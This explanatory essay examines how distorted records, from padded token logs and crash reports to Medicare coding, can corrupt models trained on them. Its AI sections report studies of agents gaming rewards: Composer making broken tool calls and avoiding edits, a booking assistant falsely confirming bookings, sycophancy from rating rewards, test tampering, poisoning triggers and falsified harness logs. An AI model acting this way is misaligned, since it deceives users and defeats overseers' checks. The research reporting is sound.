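A Meta employee ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by the number of tokens they used. Gergely reports that total use reached 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days and that Meta removed the ranking after press coverage. Amazon staff ran trivial tasks to raise their token counts, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’: Amazon’s reported tokenmaxxing might gamify AI usage* (Roytburg, 2026).

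Some of these padded sessions may have been used to train a model. GitHub says that over the past year it has trained on data from Microsoft employees, and Cursor retrains Composer on its users' responses. But GitHub does not say which employees' sessions it used, and Jackson and colleagues do not say which customers' sessions they use. As with Patternizr, an overlap in time shows only that the data could have contained bad records. One long-serving Meta engineer guessed that the ranking was really meant to produce more sessions for training.

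If padded sessions reached a model, they may have done little harm. A question that the documentation already answers can still have a correct answer, and GitHub reports that programmers accepted more suggestions after it trained a model on the Microsoft data. Padding also differs from downgrading crimes in that it makes the recorded figure too high rather than too low. But the padding shows that people will change a usage log if they think their standing depends on it.

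Employees may shape the logs even if their employer says the logs won't affect performance reviews. Amazon told employees that token counts would not affect their reviews, yet several said they worried that managers were watching anyway. Meta has made a similar promise about the clicks and keystrokes it now records, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*. If Meta's employees don't believe the promise, some may work differently while the software is running.

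### What happens when models learn from approval

A deployer that collects higher ratings than its chatbot deserves distorts the data that a model learns from. Experiments and one well-known failure show that ratings can strongly affect a model, although the users in these cases were not trying to inflate anyone's figures.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on ratings from users played by another model. In each round, the simulated users gave the answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers retrained the small model on these ratings. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them, and the chatbot soon learned to encourage them.

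The researchers then made only 2% of the users respond this way. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while it gave the other 98% proper advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language hardly changed. The descriptions suggested that the vulnerable users were gullible, but the effect persisted without that hint. Since the researchers designed the users, the experiment can't show how many real people would reward bad advice. But it shows that a model can learn to give bad advice to a small group that rewards it, even when most users reward good advice, if it can tell the two groups apart.

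A milder version of the problem appeared among real users a few months later. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a further reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thought that the ratings had probably increased the shift towards sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This early assessment does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

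The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The user trial had the same weakness as a held-out test on police records. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in it.

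Meta has published results from deliberately training its chatbot on users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction that people can give to the chatbot's messages. They trained one model to predict which messages would receive a heart, then rewarded the chatbot for messages that this model scored highly, as well as for being helpful and safe.

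The researchers released three versions of the chatbot to randomly chosen users, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The version with a small reward for predicted hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the version with no such reward, and the one with a larger reward received 28% more. Users had been giving hearts to about one message in a thousand, so the larger increase amounts to roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The chatbot's helpfulness and safety scores fell, and when training strongly rewarded hearts, it began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

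The recording rate helps explain this. A heart records that a user was pleased, but many pleased users never give one. Han and colleagues found that hearts were concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, such as personal writing, and that people often used them to say a warm goodbye. Users rarely gave hearts to refusals, even when refusing was right. But the training data treated every message without a heart as a negative example, so the chatbot learned what makes people press the button as well as what makes an answer good.

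### Poisoning is a different problem

People sometimes cite research on data poisoning as evidence that a few bad records can ruin a model. In a poisoning attack, someone adds examples to the training data to make the model misbehave. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many examples an attacker would need in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

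Researchers trained 72 language models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). They included some training documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by random text, then checked whether the phrase made the trained models produce gibberish. It did at every model size with 250 such documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

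Gibberish is easy to produce, and the study did not test whether the effect would survive the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. Still, the study is strong evidence that the share of training data an attacker controls can be a poor measure of the risk.

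The result does not directly apply to a deployer that hides its failures. An attacker's trigger phrase appears nowhere else, so no clean document counteracts what the model learns about it. A deployer's false records are usually mixed with accurate records of similar tasks. If a deployer marks 250 failures as successes among a million records of the same kind of task, the recorded success rate rises by only 0.025 percentage points. The deployer also wants to improve its figures and would usually prefer the model to learn the truth, whereas an attacker wants to change the model.

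The difference is smaller if the deployer's work is unusual. A firm that handles an obscure kind of insurance claim might supply nearly all the records about such claims. Few honest records would then contradict the firm's logs, even if those logs were a tiny part of the developer's data. This follows from how models learn from examples, but neither the poisoning study nor the experiments with simulated users tested it.

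An attacker can also use ratings. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a user who could only write prompts and rate the answers could make a model repeat false claims after a few hundred interactions. In their test with direct access to the training data, 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000 led a small model to choose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions. That figure is an upper limit, because an ordinary user cannot write training examples and would contribute much less than a tenth of the data for a popular chatbot.

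### When the agent writes part of the record

An agent can distort its own record without a deployer's help, as Cursor found when it trained its agent Composer on live use. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its reward.

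Discarding tasks with broken calls has an effect similar to leaving crimes unreported. Suppose an agent completes 90% of 50 easy tasks and 20% of 50 hard ones. A complete record would show 55 successes in 100 tasks. If the agent instead makes a broken call on every hard task and the developer discards those cases, the record shows 45 successes in 50 tasks. The success rate appears to rise from 55% to 90%, although users get ten fewer tasks done. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

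Composer also learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Good programmers ask questions too, so no single conversation would have looked wrong. The change was visible only across many conversations, where the share of responses containing an edit fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are more likely than a simulation to catch an agent using such tricks, because people who need working code will notice when they do not get it. Their live results give this some support. In one trial, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But a user's complaint can correct the agent only if it enters the training data, and the examples with broken calls did not. The company itself reported both problems but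 did not say how often they occurred.

Agents can also report work that they have not done. In one simulation, Williams and colleagues trained a travel-booking assistant whose booking tool always returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to give poor ratings if the assistant mentioned it, so the assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. If a developer later treated that conversation as a record of a completed booking, the record would be false even though the customer was satisfied.

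The researchers tried using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training. The filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. The second model was good at spotting open encouragement of harm in other settings but often missed this kind of steering.

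A coding agent may be able to change the test as well as the report. Developers often score code by running tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works. An agent with permission to edit the tests could weaken one until faulty code passes. The code and the test would then agree, just as a police narrative agrees with its crime category once an officer has rewritten the narrative. Researchers call this measurement tampering, because the system changes the measurement instead of the thing it measures. Williams and colleagues describe it as closely related to what their assistants did. Developers can detect it more easily if they have evidence that the agent cannot edit, such as the airline's own list of bookings or a separate copy of the tests.

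### How far the police comparison goes

Most deployers have no stake in a developer's training, but their staff may still have reasons to distort the logs. A shop gains nothing if OpenAI's next model is slightly worse at refunds, and it may even prefer to share its failures so that OpenAI can fix them. New York's police commanders had no stake in Patternizr either, only in how their superiors judged them. Similarly, a customer-service manager whose bonus depends on the share of problems solved has a reason to close tickets early, whether or not anyone will train a model on them.

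A more substantial difference is that software automatically saves everything a customer and a chatbot typed, whereas an officer chooses which details of a robbery to write down. A conversation log is therefore more like the recording of an emergency call than a complaint report. If the shop marks a conversation as solved when the customer was still asking for a refund, the developer can see this by reading the log. But the log does not show what happened afterwards, such as whether the refund arrived, so the developer may have to rely on the deployer for that information.

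Developers also train models on records from many deployers, whereas a precinct's crimes are recorded by a single police department. If one deployer hides its failures and a thousand others do not, the effect on a general model should be small. This protection fails if most deployers distort their records in the same direction, which could happen if they all bought customer-service software that counted a customer's silence as success. It may also fail for a deployer whose work the model can distinguish from the rest, as the model in the simulation distinguished the 2% of users who were vulnerable.

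The comparison with CompStat is closest when an organisation trains a model on its own logs and then deploys it. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes a medication assistant that learned from past conversations and now asks thousands of users a day about their symptoms before it recommends over-the-counter medicines. An automatic grader scores conversations, and the operators can adjust it to suit new safety rules or business needs. They tested the assistant against its predecessor for four weeks with live users. There is no sign that anyone distorted the logs or the scores. But managers of such a service who had to show better results every month would control the records, the definition of success and the training, and no other deployers' logs would dilute their mistakes.

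## Do crash, incident and billing reports show the same problem?

Software saves most usage logs automatically, and few users expect a regulator to read them. A company that reports a crash or a safety incident is more like a police precinct, because it describes its own conduct to an authority that can penalise it. Medical billing can give the writer a reason to record more problems rather than fewer, because in part of the American Medicare programme the government pays insurers more for patients whose records show more illness.

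### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran her over and stopped with her underneath. Its detection system did not register her there, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, on a form that calls for a description of events before, during and after a crash. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA by video call the morning after the crash but left out the dragging. They tried to play a video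 of the crash, but technical problems kept the part with the dragging from playing.

According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, its settlement with Cruise, the company sent the agency the full video that day, before filing its written report. But neither the narrative in that report nor the follow-up report of 11 October mentioned that the car had moved again after it stopped. Cruise first described the dragging in an update on 3 November.

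NHTSA said Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports, and in September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.5 million. Two months later, the company accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors can pursue the charge only if Cruise breaks the terms of a three-year agreement. California's utilities regulator fined Cruise another $112,500 (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). The state's motor vehicle department had already revoked the company's licence (Fortune, 2024), and Cruise had recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software.

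Cruise's admission is clearer evidence of intent than most of what investigators found in New York, where they often could not tell deliberate misclassification from a mistake. But Cruise made it in a deal that spared the company a trial, and it does not establish what each employee meant to do. Cruise also gave the regulator the video on the first day, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide the dragging for long. Even so, the written record stayed false for a month, and anyone who had only the two reports would have learned that the car hit a pedestrian and stopped, but not about the dragging.

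Leaving out the dragging resembles leaving a shove out of a robbery report. The crash report gave the correct time, place and first impact, but omitted the detail that reflected worst on its writer.

Cruise then reviewed its earlier crash reports and amended four to add details about what its driving system had done. All four crashes happened at low speed and caused no severe injuries. The settlement does not include the number of reports that Cruise reviewed or a statement that anyone left these details out on purpose, so the amendments are not enough to determine how often the company misreported.

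### The crash-reporting order

NHTSA first ordered companies to report such crashes in 2021. The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver-assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as the one in Cruise's taxis, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed while a human driver stays fully engaged. A crash counts if the system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

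The current rules are in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag going off, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
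| Property damage only | Monthly report, with exceptions | No report |

Under the earlier version, Cruise had to file its first report within one day and update it on the tenth day. Companies now update a report only when they learn something materially new. They also no longer file a monthly report when they have no crashes to declare. That saves paperwork, but a company that hides a crash no longer has to state that nothing happened, a statement that a regulator could have checked.

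The order also has a $1,000 damage threshold. If another car bumps a stationary driverless taxi and nobody is hurt, the operator has to report the crash only if it reasonably expects the damage to exceed that amount. An operator could shade that estimate, as a desk officer could undervalue a stolen suitcase to keep the theft below New York's threshold for grand larceny, which is also $1,000. But if the taxi hits something, or no other vehicle is involved, the operator has to report the damage however small it is. So the only crashes an operator can avoid reporting by giving a low estimate are those its software is least likely to have caused.

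NHTSA's reporting website is better protected than the Washington police system, in which staff could change an approved report's category without a second approval. A company can't edit a submitted report and has to file a new version instead, and the public data show the version number. This makes later changes visible, but Cruise's omission was in the first version.

A company that fails to report fully or truthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Some people who commented on the order in 2026 also wanted reports to be independently verified. NHTSA declined in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), its notice renewing the scheme. It argued that verification would delay the reports, and that it already compares them with police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints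 and investigates further when necessary. This is a reasonable position for an early-warning system, because the people reading the reports can follow up suspicious ones, but a model trained on the published file cannot.

### Why one company's count is hard to compare with another's

A company has to report only the crashes it knows about. A driverless taxi carries many sensors and usually sends its operator detailed data, but most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners, and some send the manufacturer very little. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, warns that a manufacturer with better data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

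Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of another in Philadelphia when federal investigators called a month after that crash. Consumer Reports (2026) cited both cases and asked NHTSA to clarify that manufacturers able to monitor their cars must do so. NHTSA kept its definition, under which the duty to report begins when a company receives information about a crash from any source. A manufacturer can therefore lawfully report fewer crashes by collecting less data, though there is no evidence that Ford intended this.

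Tesla collects a great deal of data, but it filed many crash reports several months or more after the crashes. NHTSA had generally required companies to report within one or five days of learning of a reportable crash, and in August 2025 it opened an inquiry into the delays. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the fault, according to Claims Journal (2025). NHTSA then sent Tesla detailed questions in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). The late reports are a breach if Tesla knew of the crashes well before filing, but they are not evidence that it falsified anything.

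The published file also leaves out how many miles each company's cars have driven. The two imaginary companies in this table show why a reader needs both the mileage and the share of crashes each company hears about.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10 million | 4 million |
| True crashes | 50 | 32 |
| Crashes the company learns of and reports | 48 | 16 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 4.8 | 4.0 |
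| True crashes per million miles | 5.0 | 8.0 |

A looks three times as dangerous as B by raw crash count. Dividing by mileage removes most of the gap, but B still looks slightly safer, even though its cars crash 60% more often per mile. This is because A records 96% of its crashes and B records only 50%, a difference that dividing by mileage cannot correct.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, tried to use the file to compare driverless cars with human drivers. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) reported that it had to discard 25% of the separate records it examined because the event happened off public roads, a person was driving, or there was no crash. It then set aside 78% of the remaining crashes as milder than those people normally report to the police, which left about 17% of the records (0.75 × 0.22). The driverless companies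 had recorded scrapes that human drivers don't normally report, so a comparison that included them would make the companies' cars look worse than they are.

IIHS asked NHTSA for standard mileage reports and a single up-to-date record for each crash. It also asked NHTSA to stop companies from redacting whole narratives, which they can do by claiming that they contain confidential business information. NHTSA still receives the full text, but outsiders cannot compare a redacted narrative with the rest of the form. In response to requests for mileage, NHTSA said that the scheme was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons and that the agency can ask for mileage during an investigation. NHTSA plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which would reopen these questions.

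Companies also publish their own safety statistics and can choose the definitions. Senator Markey's office objected in a letter that Tesla counts a crash against its Full Self-Driving software, a Level 2 system, only if the software was active within five seconds of the crash, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. If a driver took control ten seconds before a collision, the crash would be missing from Tesla's figure even if nobody wrote a false report. However, a long window can include crashes that the driver caused after taking control.

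### Who decides that an AI incident is serious

The European Union's AI Act requires similar reports for AI in general. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it.

A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically, and both provider and deployer must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider must also collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale. Deployers may supply some of this data. *Article 73* (2024) of the Act requires the provider to report any serious incident to the national authority of the country where it happened. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and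 irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies. It must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident (sooner for deaths and some other cases). Suppose a hospital uses software to decide which patients a doctor sees first, and a patient the software ranked low dies in the waiting room. If the provider concludes that the cause was too few staff rather than the software, it may file no report. A company has less discretion under NHTSA's order, because it must report a qualifying crash whether or not it thinks its software was to blame.

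A deployer that identifies a serious incident will have to tell the provider and the authorities, which will give the authorities a second source. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this duty and the logging rules, explaining that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The dates below follow from the amended *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
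|---|---|---|
| Build high-risk systems that log events | Provider | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Keep the logs | Provider and deployer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Monitor use and pass on serious incidents | Deployer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Monitor high-risk systems after sale | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Report serious incidents with high-risk systems | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
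| Report serious incidents with the most capable general-purpose models | Provider | 2 August 2025 |

The 2027 date applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software. The 2028 date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* lists monitoring after sale and incident reporting as applying since August 2026. That is formally correct, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so a provider could argue that these duties cover no system until December 2027. The deadline for guidance supports that argument. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

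The European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents, with a reporting template, in September 2025. The draft covers only high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for the most capable ones, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The postponement did not affect that duty.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, regulates developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

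The law's definition covers four kinds of event: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control of a model that causes death or injury; and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone therefore does not qualify by itself. The fourth kind depends heavily on judgement, because the developer has to decide whether its model was deceptive and whether the deception was dangerous enough, usually from evidence that only the developer holds.

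Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for failing to report. Members of the public can also report incidents, so an employee who disagrees with the company's decision can file a report. The law exempts the reports from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a low total means that few incidents happened or that developers read the definition narrowly.

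### When insurers gain from recording more illness

Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, lets its members choose a private plan under a scheme called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a monthly sum for each member. In simplified form,

payment = base rate × risk score

The risk score estimates how much the member's care will cost, based on age, sex and recorded diagnoses. If the base rate is $1,000 a month and a diagnosis adds 0.2 to the score, recording it earns the insurer another $2,400 a year. Without this adjustment, insurers would lose money on sick people and try to avoid them. In traditional Medicare, the government mostly pays doctors for the services they provide, so a doctor gains little by listing every condition a patient has.

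*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) measured the difference by looking at counties where the share of people in private plans changed. When people only switch between private plans and traditional Medicare, the county's average health should stay about the same, so a rise in its average risk score points to a change in coding. The paper estimated that people in private plans had scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare.

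The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which advises Congress, estimated in its March 2025 *Report to the Congress* that more intensive coding would add about $40 billion, or 10%, to payments to private Medicare plans in 2025, even after the government's standard deduction for it. Insurers dispute the commission's methods. The effect has probably fallen since, because in 2026 Medicare finished phasing in a formula that pays nothing extra for some diagnoses that private plans had recorded unusually often.

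Some of the additional diagnoses behind the $40 billion are correct but were not recorded by doctors in traditional Medicare, so the figure is not an estimate of fraud. For those patients, the incentive makes the record more complete. Other diagnoses are more doubtful. In 2024 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that insurers had received $7.5 billion for 2023 for diagnoses that appeared only in health risk assessments, often done at home, or in chart reviews linked to them. No other record showed a visit, test or treatment for the condition, so either the patient did not have it or nobody was treating it.

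The payment formula is a simple learned model already in use, which the government fits to past records. But those records come from traditional Medicare, where the incentive to add diagnoses is weak. Intensive coding therefore affects the records Medicare uses when it applies the formula to private plans, not the records used to fit it.

Fitting the formula to the private plans' own records would cause a different error. Suppose 100 patients have a severe form of a disease that costs $5,000 a year to treat, and insurers record the same diagnosis for 100 patients with a mild form that costs $1,000. The old formula pays $5,000 for each of the 200 patients, which is $400,000 too much in total. A formula fitted to the new records would pay the average cost, $3,000, for each patient. The total would then be right, but an insurer that had not padded its records and listed only the severe cases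 would receive $2,000 too little for each one.

### A model that mistook cost for illness

In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the best-known failure of a model trained on American billing data, which was unrelated to padded diagnoses. Hospitals and insurers used this commercial model to choose patients for extra care. It used insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs for the following year, and its users treated a high predicted cost as a sign of serious illness.

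The researchers compared the scores of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital with the patients' medical records. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care, so the model scored them as healthier than they were.

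The bills were accurate, but using costs as the label for illness was a mistake. Neither an audit of every bill against the treatment given nor a held-out test on costs would have revealed it. The researchers found the problem because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results such as blood pressure and blood sugar. If the programme had selected patients by illness, Black patients would have made up 47% of those above the threshold instead of 18%.

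They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. But replacing cost with recorded illness is also risky, because insurers that run private Medicare plans are paid more when they record more illness. The new label would therefore need a check against something like laboratory results, which do not raise the payment by themselves.

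### What a model would learn from each record

| Record | Main distortion | What a model would learn | Known model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | Crashes that the company missed or described too mildly | Which crashes companies hear about, and how they describe them | None |
| AI incident reports | Incidents that the developer judged not serious enough | Where developers draw the line | None |
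| Diagnoses in private Medicare plans | Conditions added because they raise payments | That a diagnosis is milder and cheaper than it really is | Medicare's formula scores these diagnoses but was fitted to other records |
| Medical costs | Too little spending on people with poor access to care | Who receives expensive care | The model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied |

Omissions like Cruise's could distort a model that predicted crash severity from the companies' narratives, especially if companies left out the same kind of detail whenever their software performed badly. One such report among thousands would change little. Unequal reporting between companies would matter more, because the model could use a company's name, or vehicle details that reveal it, to predict severity, much as a crime forecast uses the precinct. Driving software is much less exposed because it learns mainly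 from sensor recordings, and Cruise's recording showed the dragging.

Incident reports under the EU and Californian laws are too new and too few to be much use as training data. If an authority later used them to train software to identify incidents that deserve attention, the data would contain hardly any of the cases that developers had decided not to report, so the software could not learn that those decisions were wrong.

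Cruise's false reports and the excess payment from intensive coding are both documented, but neither has led to a published case of an AI model going wrong because it was trained on the altered records. Obermeyer and colleagues measured harm from a model that was making decisions about patients, but that harm came from accurate bills.

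## What protects a model that has to learn from such records?

Engineers who suspect that a record is distorted can try to correct it or refuse to train a model on it. Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist who co-founded PredPol, argues in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018) that researchers should find and correct the biases in police data instead of rejecting the data out of hand or accepting them uncritically. Richardson and colleagues doubt that developers can separate good police records from bad ones, and they quote his conclusion as an example of the assumption they question.

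### Repair or reject

Brantingham supports his case with a simulation of 620 crimes, using a model in which each crime briefly raises the risk of another. He deleted between 2% and 20% of the crimes at random, to imitate downgrading, and estimated the model again. The estimated background rate of crime fell as he deleted more crimes. But with one exception, the average estimates stayed within the normal variation between complete data sets until he had deleted about a fifth of the crimes.

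This is less reassuring than it sounds because deleting crimes at random gives every crime the same recording rate, which is the least harmful kind of under-recording. Brantingham says this is not particularly realistic, and he sets deliberate undercounting aside. The result also depends on the small number of crimes. With 62,000 crimes instead of 620, the normal variation would be about a tenth as large as a share of the total, and a 10% shortfall would fall well outside it.

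Repair works only if engineers can learn how the recording rate differs between the situations the model distinguishes. They need evidence that the writers of the records do not control. That evidence has to cover the years in the training data, because better reporting in later years does not correct the older records. Richardson and colleagues point out that when a court orders a police department to reform, hardly anyone considers those older records.

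Rejecting the model is justified only if the data are bad, the outside evidence is unobtainable, and the alternative is better. A department that gives up its forecasting software still has to decide where to send patrols, and its commanders would probably consult the same crime figures. Rejection is easier to defend when the department could do without the tool altogether.

*Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study when a learner should ignore a source that has a stake in the result. In the simplest case, the right value for a model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the source wants the model to use a value higher by b. The learner knows this but cannot verify the source's reports. If b is 0.1, the source can still credibly report whether the right value is above or below 0.3. If b is 0.25 or more, the learner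 has no reason to respond to the report.

When there are several values to learn, reports can still be informative about those on which the two sides have no conflict, at least under some symmetry assumptions. In a robbery report, for example, the street and the hour may be reliable even if the account of force is not. The theory also assumes that nobody can check a report, but people can check many crime reports. Richardson and colleagues are therefore right about a model that has only the record to learn from, while Brantingham's programme is reasonable where somebody can get evidence from outside the record.

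### Who classifies, and what happens to the first entry

A department can take crime classification away from people who are judged on the totals and give it to reviewers outside the precinct, who gain nothing from a low count there. Washington's police agreed to restore such a review and expect it to be fully working by the start of 2027. The review requires money for trained staff, and its independence is limited because the new office will be part of the police chief's executive office.

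Reviewers also see only what the officer wrote. In a sample of 107 reports that Washington supervisors had sent back, the D.C. Office of the Inspector General found that 66 had blank or inadequate narratives or lacked other required information. A reviewer can easily spot a blank narrative, but can't easily tell when a well-written one leaves out a shove.

Software can also keep the original entry and save each change as a new version, recording who made it and when. Engineers can then train a model on the first version or the last, and check whether one precinct downgrades felonies to misdemeanours more often than others. Storage is cheap, but somebody has to read the change logs, which nobody in Washington routinely did. The method fails if the original entry is false.

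Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, demonstrated this failure with AI agents. An agent runs inside a harness, software that passes messages between the model and its tools and writes the log. The researchers protected one harness's log with a hash chain, a series of codes that no longer match if anyone edits an earlier entry. They then made the harness write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the logs after the harness wrote them.

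Logs can also lose information without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, it rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of 28 logs in one set of runs lacked calls that the model had made, although all 28 looked complete.

### A record made by someone else

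Dai and colleagues found the missing calls because they kept a second log outside the harness, which recorded all traffic with the model and all programs that the agent started. They compared the two logs by fixed rules. In the strictest test, they wrote the rules before the runs. The comparison detected 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

Reading the logs carefully was much less effective. In an earlier set of runs, the AI reader that was best at telling altered logs from unaltered ones flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% and 10%. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers examined kept a log that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

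A second record protects a model only if a different party controls it. Whoever runs the system could also rewrite the outside log, so the researchers compared it with the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, and all matched. The experiments covered coding tasks of up to seven minutes. A log of computer traffic also does not record what happens away from the computer.

Linking two records can reveal how much one of them omits. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, cites a French project that linked police records to other data on 59,714 people injured on the roads. The police had recorded only 37.7% of them. The study also notes that police tend to miss more of the injuries to vulnerable road users, so the recording rate differs between groups that a model might be used to compare.

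The same method could estimate the recording rate for precinct A in the earlier example, where the police recorded 70 of 100 thefts. Suppose shops in A log 50 thefts themselves, and 35 of these also appear in the police record. The estimated recording rate is then 35 out of 50, or 70%. This estimate is right only if the police record thefts from shops at the same rate as other thefts. If they take a shop manager more seriously than a tourist, 70% is too high for A as a whole.

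### Checking a sample

Where no second record exists, auditors can recheck a random sample, which has to include low-stakes categories such as lost property. Staff need time to find and question victims, and the sample still misses crimes for which nobody wrote a report.

Auditors can spend this time better by checking some kinds of record more often than others. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, worked out how to do this for a home exam in which students report their own scores, from 0 to 1. Every student receives at least a minimum grade, g, and the teacher does not check anyone who reports g or less. The teacher checks a higher reported score, t, with probability

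(t − g) / (t + f)

where a student caught lying receives a grade of −f. Suppose the minimum grade is 0.2 and a student falsely reports 0.8. If the worst possible grade is 0, the teacher has to check such reports 75% of the time. The student then expects 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2, which is no better than the minimum. If the teacher can impose a grade of −1, checking 33% of the time is enough.

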